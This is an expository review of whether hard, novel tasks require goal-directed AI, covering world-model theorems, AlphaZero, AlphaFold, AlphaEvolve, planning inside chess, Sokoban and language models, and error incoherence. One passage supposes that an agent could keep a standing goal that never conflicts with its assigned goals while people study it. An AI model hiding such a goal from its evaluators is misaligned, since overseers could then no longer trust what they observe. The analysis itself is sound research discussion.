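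In 1996, Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, settled part of the dispute with a proof. They used a standard logic puzzle in which someone has to set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". They turned these puzzles into planning problems that share the same actions and the same goal and differ only in their starting state. A universal plan for that goal would therefore have to solve every puzzle with n variables, and no solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps. If the plan were both small and fast, it would give a quick way to solve a whole class of puzzles that nearly all complexity theorists believe has none. (Here "small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow only polynomially with the problem.)

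The result covers arbitrary planning problems, so it doesn't rule out Blockhead. Jonsson and Backstrom also show that a small, fast universal plan exists wherever a computer can find the shortest solution quickly. The plan can run a planner after every step and output the first action of the shortest solution. This counts as a universal plan because it assigns an action to every situation, yet it plans at run time. They also cite a 1994 result by Bart Selman, which implies that some goals in the world of blocks almost certainly have no small, fast universal plan that always takes the shortest route. Selman's result doesn't apply to Blockhead because Blockhead doesn't look for the shortest route.

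A task can have a huge number of possible situations and still not require run-time planning, if the designer can find structure that makes most of those situations equivalent, as with stacks of blocks.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Unlike a universal plan, which serves one goal, an agent that accepts many goals needs a suitable action for every combination of situation and goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of such an agent contain a world model, meaning information that can be used to predict how the environment responds to actions.

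The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s' with a probability P that doesn't change over time. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal names one or more desired states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists several simple goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth, n, is the number of these sub-goals. A composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences, and its depth is that of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by completing a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

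The agent is a goal-conditioned policy with a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. Suppose the best policy would repair the machine or alert an engineer 60% of the time. A robot with δ = 0.1 must then succeed at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works internally, how its developers trained it or whether its preferences are consistent.

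Theorem 1 applies to depths above 1. It says that an observer who knows only the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error at depth 11 is √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24. At depth 101 it is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075. The table gives the maximum error for other failure rates, still with P = 0.5.

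| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |

The top right value is useless, since guessing 0.5 for any probability gives an error of at most 0.5. But an agent that fails 90% of the time at depth 1,001 reveals slightly more about its environment than one that fails 10% of the time at depth 101. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore have accurate information about its environment if it can achieve long enough sequences of goals.

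The agent may still know little about rare events. If P = 0.01, the maximum error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent could therefore meet the standard while treating a 1% risk of an explosion as zero.

### Either-or goals

The proof works by offering the agent a choice and watching its first action. Suppose pressing a button opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find this number from a robot's policy. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

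- start with action a, then press the button ten times and have the hatch open at most k times
- start with action b, then press the button ten times and have the hatch open more than k times

After each press, the robot goes back to the button and tries again. The two options can't both succeed, and the first action commits the robot to one of them.

If k = 2, the chance of at most two openings is about 38%, so the robot should bet on more than two. If k = 3, the chance of at most three openings is about 65%, so it should switch to betting on at most three. An observer who raises k one step at a time sees the switch at 3 out of 10 and infers a probability of about 0.3. The observer needs only the robot's first action for each goal and never has to let it press the button. Ten presses give a goal of depth 21, because each press adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one.

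A less competent robot might switch at the wrong point. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4 and still meet the standard. With more presses, the switch points that meet the standard make up a smaller share of the range, so greater depth makes the estimate more accurate.

The observer can recover the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result. A small set of either-or goals is enough to recover each probability, so the proof doesn't require the agent to succeed at every possible goal.

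This is a better result than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite to show that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy must be deterministic. A controller that takes the same action in every state could meet that condition without containing any information about the system.

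### Immediate goals and imperfect agents

The formula in Theorem 1 gives no useful limit at depth 1. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about agents that are competent only at immediate goals, where the desired result must follow the agent's first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy gives no information about the value of any single transition probability.

Suppose a robot has to open a door with one pull of a lever, and it always picks the left lever over the right one. An observer can infer that the left lever is at least as likely to work, but both levers might work 90% of the time or 1% of the time. The proof relies on the same possibility. If every action has the same effect, every policy is optimal, so the policy is compatible with any probabilities.

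Theorem 2 shows only that such agents can do without world models; they may still have them. Because "immediate" means after a single action, the theorem doesn't apply to Gillen and Barnett's four-hour research assistant. That assistant would have to achieve many sub-goals in sequence, and Theorem 1 suggests that doing this for many different requests would require a good deal of knowledge.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that break the assumptions of Theorem 1. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most 5 possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then used a simplified version of their method to recover the probabilities of those results.

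All the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The method worked fairly well anyway. For agents with 10,000 steps of training, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. For agents with only 500 steps, the error started at 0.171 and never fell below 0.155, even at depth 600. This is probably because deeper goals can reveal only what the agent has learned, and these agents had learned very little.

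The experiment is weak evidence about agents built without a world model, because every agent tested had one. Each agent learned estimates of the probabilities and planned with them, and the method recovered similar estimates from the agent's choices alone. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on imperfect agents, but not that other kinds of training would produce a world model.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

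*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two assumptions from Theorem 1. The first was that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. An agent that chooses at random can also reveal a world model, but only if its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two either-or options would succeed half the time whatever the value of k, so it would do at least half as well as the best policy while revealing nothing.

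The guarantee is also weaker for agents that choose at random. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the maximum error is about 0.12 instead of 0.075. Cifuentes finds this unsurprising, because randomised methods often require less understanding. For instance, an efficient randomised test for whether a number is prime uses fairly simple facts about arithmetic, while the efficient test without randomness relies on deeper mathematics.

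The second assumption was that the agent always sees what state it is in. Cifuentes proved that the result for randomised agents still holds when the agent gets only partial information, or even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because of the kind of goals used. The robot in the earlier example only has to decide at the start whether to bet on at most k openings. After that, it can wander at random, because it will eventually return to the button and press it enough times, though it may not know that it has achieved the goal.

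The goals still refer to the true states, including those the agent can't see. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing in every state could be optimal while knowing nothing about the environment. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. This limits how general the extension to hidden states is. A real scientist, for example, usually can't see the true state of a cell, and has to choose experiments using the available measurements and finish before the funding runs out.

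Cifuentes also separates a goal's depth from its width, the number of alternative sequences that would achieve it. The goals in the original proof are very wide. For example, the goal "exactly 25 openings in 50 presses" has a width of about 1.3 × 10^14, because there are that many ways to distribute the 25 openings among the 50 presses. Cifuentes showed that goals of width 2 are enough for deterministic agents, and that the error then shrinks faster with depth n, in proportion to log n / n.

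These goals ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the hatch opens with probability 0.2. Seven failures in a row have a probability of about 0.21, so a perfect agent prefers them to a single success. Eight failures have a probability of about 0.17, so the agent prefers the single success. An observer can infer from these two choices alone that the true probability is between about 0.188 and 0.204.

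Depth corresponds roughly to the length of a task, but it counts sub-goals, not actions. A single sub-goal, such as eventually reaching some state, might take a thousand actions. Greater depth doesn't make a task hard in Gillen and Barnett's sense. In the proofs, the agent mostly repeats one transition, which is closer to adding numbers from a list than to designing a rocket.

Width is a poor measure of diversity. The goal "25 openings in 50 presses" covers a huge number of sequences, but they all involve the same button and hatch, and a person who understood one would understand them all. The range of states and actions that the goals involve is a better measure. If an agent can achieve goals about only one room, the proof recovers the probabilities for that room and may reveal nothing about the rest of the building. With diversity measured this way, the theorems support a link between diversity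 and knowledge, because an agent that is competent across more of the environment must have information about more of it.

### From a world model to a goal

Gillen's restated argument that hard tasks require true beliefs fits these results much better than his original argument about goals. The theorems assume that the agent succeeds at goals and derive information about the environment, not about what the agent wants.

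Richens and colleagues compare their result with two other procedures. Planning starts with a world model and a goal and works out a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and a world model and infers the goal. Their method starts with a policy and the goals and recovers the world model. Since the observer supplies the goals, the method can't provide evidence that the agent had goals of its own.

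Some older theorems assign both beliefs and preferences to an agent. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in effect that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if it were maximising expected value according to some set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign a world model and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random, so this kind of description is weak evidence about what an agent has learned. It seems to be weak evidence of internal goal-directedness for the same reason.

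The agents in the new theorems are also easy to redirect. The maintenance robot would have to be competent at repairing the machine, and just as competent at breaking it if someone set that goal. This is the kind of system that Christiano described. A strong standing goal would make the standard harder to meet, because the agent would have to pursue its assigned goal whenever the two conflicted. But the theorems don't rule out standing goals, because an agent could have one that never conflicts with its assigned goals in the environment where people study it.

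Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A ferry timetable that follows the tides contains information about them, and a patient reader could work some of it out, but no part of the timetable predicts anything. The theorems would also apply to a giant lookup table that stored the right action for every history and goal.

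Ginsberg's argument about storage makes such a table very implausible in practice. For the experiment's small environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, Cifuentes's formula gives roughly 2^2,200 goals of depth 11 and width 2, and no computer could store an answer to each. A buildable agent would have to exploit some structure, and an obvious way is to store the transition probabilities and work out what to do after receiving the goal. This is a decent reason to expect run-time planning in very general agents, and some researchers have found signs of planning inside networks. But the storage argument isn't a proof, because learned routines like Blockhead's might exploit the structure in some other way.

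Blockhead isn't a counterexample to Theorem 1, even though it acts correctly in all 10^56 arrangements without a world model. It can only copy stacks, so it would fail at most other goals involving the same blocks. A project to cure cancer, one of Gillen and Barnett's examples, also has one main goal. Theorem 1 would apply to the AI working on it only if the project's sub-goals were varied enough, or if people could use the same AI for many other projects.

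### Why the environment leaves out most of the difficulty

In Richens and colleagues' environment, the goal of eventually reaching a state has no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach any given state with probability 1, since the number of states is finite and every state is reachable from every other. If "cancer cured" were one of these states, an agent could eventually reach it without knowing anything. The theorems rely on sequences in which the agent has to choose between uncertain results. They don't cover the problem of finding one successful series of actions among 10^44 before time runs out.

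The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also rules out irreversible mistakes, such as a researcher using up the only sample of a rare tissue.

Novelty fits the model even less well. The transition probabilities never change, and both the agent and the person setting the goals work with a fixed set of states. An agent might receive a new goal, such as visiting familiar rooms in a new order, but no new kind of room can appear. Scientists who discover a new type of particle or cell have to change the list of possible states, and the theorems don't describe how an agent could do that.

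Richens and colleagues distinguish success at new goals in the same environment from success in changed environments. Richens and Tom Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a reactor always rise together. An agent can learn how each of its usual actions affects both without knowing which one drives the other. If an engineer then fits a valve that holds the pressure constant, the agent can't predict the temperature unless it knows whether pressure was driving temperature. Adapting to changes like this therefore requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals under the old conditions.

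Together, these results give some support to the idea that more novelty requires more knowledge, though Theorem 1 alone implies little about novelty. Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can feasibly learn a model of the environment beforehand, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks, so it will need to learn some things during the task. The speed of its interactions with the world then limits how fast it can learn. Gillen and Barnett reached a similar conclusion from the history of science, but they also argued that the AI would have to choose what to learn with the project in mind, which no theorem here covers.

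## Systems that solve hard problems in one domain

Some specialised AI systems routinely find a rare successful series of actions before time runs out, a problem the theorems don't cover. Others have advanced science without choosing a series of actions at all. Both kinds help test the argument, because each system handles a task with some but not all of the four properties. For example, if a system handles a task with a large search space without being goal-directed in some sense, then a large search space alone doesn't require goal-directedness in that sense.

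### Search in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions and shogi about 10^71, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Go is a clear example of an outcome-oriented task. Anyone can check who has won, but no scientist managed to write rules of thumb that made a program play well.

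Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. A neural network guides the search by assigning each legal move a probability and estimating who will win from the positions it reaches. The search spends most of its time on moves that look promising by either measure, and AlphaZero plays the move it has explored most. Training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search selects and the winner of the game, so that it guides later searches better.

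This guidance compensates for a much slower search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading chess engine, examined 70 million. Even Stockfish would need more than 10^31 years to examine 10^47 positions, so both programs have to skip nearly all of them.

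Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much the search adds to the network. They used Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score (counting a draw as half) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In one tournament, the part of AlphaZero's network that suggests moves had a rating of 1777 by itself. With 400 rounds of search before each move, AlphaZero had a rating of 2470. The 693-point difference implies that the version with search would score about 98% against the version without it.

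AlphaZero's developers gave it the objective of winning. Within a game, AlphaZero is goal-directed in its behaviour and internally, because it predicts where moves lead and selects those that lead to a win. But its search covers only legal moves on the board. It has no way to represent an action such as distracting the opponent, and it does nothing between games to make later wins more likely.

### AlphaFold and advances by prediction

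AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

AlphaFold's best-known result came in 2020 at CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

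AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape by refining an estimate over a small number of passes and then stopping, rather than trying the astronomical number of possible shapes one by one. The search happened earlier, during training, when an algorithm adjusted the network to match structures that experimenters had already worked out. The developers chose that objective. Once trained, AlphaFold chooses no experiments and takes no actions. Biologists decide which proteins to give it and what to do with the predictions.

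AlphaFold is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that every major scientific advance requires a goal-directed AI. It is a weaker counterexample to Gillen and Barnett's claim, which is about projects with all four properties. People had already chosen the question, agreed on how to score the answers and spent decades collecting well over 100,000 solved protein structures. The contest posed a familiar kind of problem about new proteins.

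### Evolving programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines a language model with a search that people designed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its main loop. The system keeps a pool of computer programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool, and the system also tries to keep the pool varied.

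One of its first results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. A program can apply the new method repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, so the small saving compounds.

A loop like this can find very rare programs if the score rises with partial progress. Suppose a good solution needs 20 improvements, and one in 1,000 of the model's changes makes the next improvement. If the score rose only once all 20 were in place, finding a solution by chance would take about 10^60 attempts. If every improvement raises the score, the loop can keep each one before looking for the next, which takes about 20,000 attempts. A real search can get stuck on a program that no single change improves, which is one reason to keep a varied pool of programs.

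The user chooses the objective, which can be most of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results. Gillen and Barnett describe an AI that would have to handle surprises like these itself.

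AlphaEvolve as a whole steers towards a high score, so it is goal-directed in the behavioural sense during a run. But the objective is code that the user can replace before the next run. The loop also doesn't need to predict which program will succeed, since it can test every candidate. The language model may do some planning when it rewrites a program, but a model that made less clever changes could still make progress more slowly.

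No part of the loop controls anything outside the problem, although people use the results there. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication as uses. In each case, people decide whether to install the new program.

Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equaled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Under matched conditions, it also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems. Much of AlphaEvolve's ability therefore seems to come from the general method rather than one company's model. However, this is weak evidence about OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026, which the company mostly attributes to a single agent with a single prompt.

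### Chess without explicit search

AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve search after receiving a problem. To test whether a large search space makes this necessary, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each estimate. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. Their largest network, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest chance.

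The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every new game soon reaches a position that wasn't in its training games. Those games contained about 530 million positions, or roughly 5 in every 10^39 of those possible in chess. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

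This is evidence against the assumption in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model that each situation requires a completely different policy. In chess, lessons from one position evidently carry over to a huge number of others.

But the network is clearly weaker than the engines that search. The table gives ratings from the same tournament, where the 270-million-parameter network was rated 2299. The values in the last column come from the Elo formula.

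| Opponent | Searches during play | Rating | Expected score of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, move suggestions only | No | 1777 | 95% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move suggestions only | No | 2292 | 51% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | Yes | 2470 | 27% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 rounds of search | Yes | 2858 | 4% |

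The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the engines had different training and most could see the history of the game. The network's Lichess rating also fell to 2299 when it played other programs instead of people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people often resign lost positions while programs play on.

Although the network plays at grandmaster level, it can fail to finish games it is winning, a weakness relevant to goal-directedness. It sees only the current position and has no record of its previous moves, so when several moves all seem certain to win, it can keep switching between winning plans without completing any of them. In one example, a smaller version with 9 million parameters ignored a checkmate in three moves and started one that took five. The researchers fixed this by having Stockfish, a search-based chess engine, choose among the leading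 moves whenever the top five all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%.

The experiment shows that excellent play in a huge search space doesn't require a search built into the player. Stockfish did the searching in advance, and training compressed the results into the network. Ruoss and colleagues point out that this method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source. No such source exists for an unsolved scientific problem.

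### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network without explicit search may still plan, because it might have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They removed its search and studied only the network that suggests moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network represents each of the 64 squares separately, which makes it easier to locate information about a move.

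They chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them. That left about 22,500 of the original 900,000. Each puzzle has one best sequence of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

To test whether the network used information about the third move, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the best move changed. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into its calculation for the original. If the network's preference for the original best move fell sharply, that square held information the network needed.

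Replacing the network's tenth-layer activity for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Doing the same for the most influential unrelated square reduced the log odds by only 0.55. Part of the network carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this part to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

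Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. A probe could be picking up information that the network doesn't use, so the interventions are the stronger evidence. Together, the two results are good evidence that the network sometimes chooses a move because of what that move makes possible later.

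The study looked only at difficult puzzles and one line of play in each, so it couldn't show whether the network compares different plans. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that it considers several lines. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

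The network can find the winning move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output was different. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles.

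The last layers seem to push the network toward safe moves, which usually makes sense but is a mistake when the winning line begins with a sacrifice, as it did in 87% of these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the bias toward safe moves is useful in some positions.

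When researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training objective did not cause the error. The network had learned a heuristic that worked in ordinary games but overrode the results of its own look-ahead in unusual ones. Adding enough search at run time corrected the error, as one would expect if novel situations favour run-time planning.

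*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In one position, the network could give checkmate immediately with its queen, but it assigned this move a probability of only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern. They also found that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel, along largely separate internal pathways.

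These networks are partly goal-directed in the internal sense. They represent future moves and use them to choose the next one, but learned habits also influence the choice and sometimes override this look-ahead. In thousands of these puzzles, the network found the winning move but played a different one, so evidence of look-ahead does not show that a network will always play the winning move it finds.

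### Learned plans in Sokoban

Leela's network learned to imitate the results of a search, so some look-ahead inside it is perhaps not surprising. Sokoban is a cleaner test of whether training for results can produce planning by itself. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an environment where irreversible mistakes of this kind can't happen.

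*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. The network's designers gave it no search procedure and no separate component for predicting the effects of actions. But it has a memory and does three rounds of computation before each move, so it has some opportunity to plan.

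Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and in which direction the agent would push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when they used the network's internal activity than when they used the picture of the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one.

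To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. The researchers altered its internal activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of its plan. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level using the long route.

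In the network's third layer, the intervention worked in 98.8% of the agent-route levels and 80.6% of the box-route levels, while random changes of about the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. The effect was weaker in the first layer, where the box intervention succeeded 56.2% of the time and random changes 31.5%. The results of the random changes varied a lot between trials, but the difference in the third layer is too large to dismiss.

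The planned routes in the agent's internal activity also became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when these representations formed. This is hard to explain if the network only stores a response for each position.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network of this type plans. Some of the network's connections encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a world model. These connections extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it, erasing its last few steps and letting another route take over. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows only that a capable agent's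 choices contain a world model, while this study shows a network using one to plan.

The Sokoban agent is the best evidence in this group that results-based training can produce internal goal-directedness without anyone designing it. But the network is small, and it plans in a world of only 64 squares. The interventions changed the agent's route but not its aim, so they provide no evidence about what it would do if someone gave it a different aim, such as keeping the boxes away from the targets.

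### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so a rhyming couplet is a simple test of whether it plans. The model could write the second line without preparation and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), only the second counts as planning, because the model must represent the future word early and this representation must influence the words leading up to it.

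*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, can plan a rhyme before writing the line. The researchers gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model started the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words. It then compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words in the middle changed too.

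The researchers also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" into the model's activity at the end of the first line in 25 poems. The model ended the second line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. However, they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans. The tools gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

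Later studies of other models disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Pushing the models' activity towards a different rhyme changed both the last word and the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less of it in the Qwen-3 models. A similar push changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the words before it didn't reliably lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers gave a model the altered words without the push, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, though the way they selected examples inflated this figure.

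In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models. In all three, they could read the second line's rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line, and more easily in larger models. But replacing this activity changed the rhyme much only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept drawing information from the word they had to rhyme with while they wrote the second line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, accounted for about 90% of the effect.

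Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Pushing a model towards a new rhyme shows that a signal at that point can control the line, while replacing the model's own activity tests whether it normally relies on a signal there. A model could respond to an added signal even if it doesn't normally rely on one.

The model's plan for a rhyme covers about ten words, and the planned word serves no further purpose once the line is finished. This shows that training to predict text can produce some planning, but it is much more limited than planning guided by an aim over months of research.

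### What the specialised systems rely on

The table gives a rough judgement of what each system shows. The goal-directedness entries apply only while the system is working on its problem.

| System | Properties of its task | Behavioural | Internal | Standing goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | Large search space, outcome-oriented | Yes | Yes, by design | No |
| AlphaFold | Outcome-oriented, slightly novel | Hardly: it takes no actions | No sign of it | No |
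| AlphaEvolve | Large search space, outcome-oriented, partly novel | Yes, for the whole loop | Little needed: it tests candidates | No |
| Chess transformer without search | Large search space, outcome-oriented | Mostly, with lapses in won games | Nobody has tested it directly | No |
| Sokoban network | Large search space, outcome-oriented | Yes | Good evidence | No sign of it |

AlphaZero plays to win every game, but this doesn't show that it has a standing goal. Nobody can ask it to do otherwise because it can't receive instructions, and it never meets a situation outside a game in which the goal could persist. If a programmer reversed the sign of its score, it would search for ways to lose, although its network would at first suggest moves that don't help it lose. Plans formed inside a network aren't standing goals either. Leela's network starts afresh with every position, so a plan for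 checkmate lasts only as long as the calculation that produced it. The Sokoban network remembers its plan from one move to the next, but the next level gives it new targets.

Supporters of Gillen and Barnett's argument can reply that none of these systems does a task with all four properties, because every task lacks diversity. AlphaZero only plays board games, and AlphaFold only predicts molecular structures. The reply is fair, because Gillen and Barnett always required the combination. But it also means that success in one domain can't refute their claim, and the planning found in chess and Sokoban systems can't confirm it.

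The reply is more than a technicality, because each system that avoids planning depends on something that a hard task lacks. The chess transformer needed billions of answers from an engine that could already play. AlphaFold needed a large collection of solved examples. AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score thousands of attempts quickly and give credit for partial progress. In cancer research, nobody has the answers in advance, and a single clinical trial can take years to produce a result.

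Critics can answer, in the spirit of Drexler's proposal for narrow services, that people could divide a large project into parts that do have these ingredients. A drug company could use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape and an evolutionary loop to improve its simulation software. But if the drug failed in patients, someone would still have to decide what to try next, as with the rocket's brittle steel.

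## Experiments on language models given longer and harder tasks

Each specialised system does one kind of task, so researchers can't use it to study how a system's behaviour changes as its tasks become more varied. Language models will attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Researchers can therefore give one model easy and hard questions, or short and long assignments, and check whether it behaves more like something pursuing a single goal as the work gets harder or longer.

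### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake every time, while one that pursues no stable goal should make different mistakes each time, or succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The study tests the "hot mess theory" that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. According to this theory, more intelligent entities behave less coherently, so a single goal describes their behaviour less well.

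The researchers gave each model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much the model's individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model always makes the same mistakes, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

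For example, suppose two models each get half of their answers right on a test with four options per question. Model A always answers half of the questions correctly, and on each of the others it gives the same wrong answer every time. Model B has a 50% chance of being right on any question, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Under the Brier score, one of three ways the study measures error, a wrong answer scores 2 and a right answer scores 0.

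| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error per question | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 67% |

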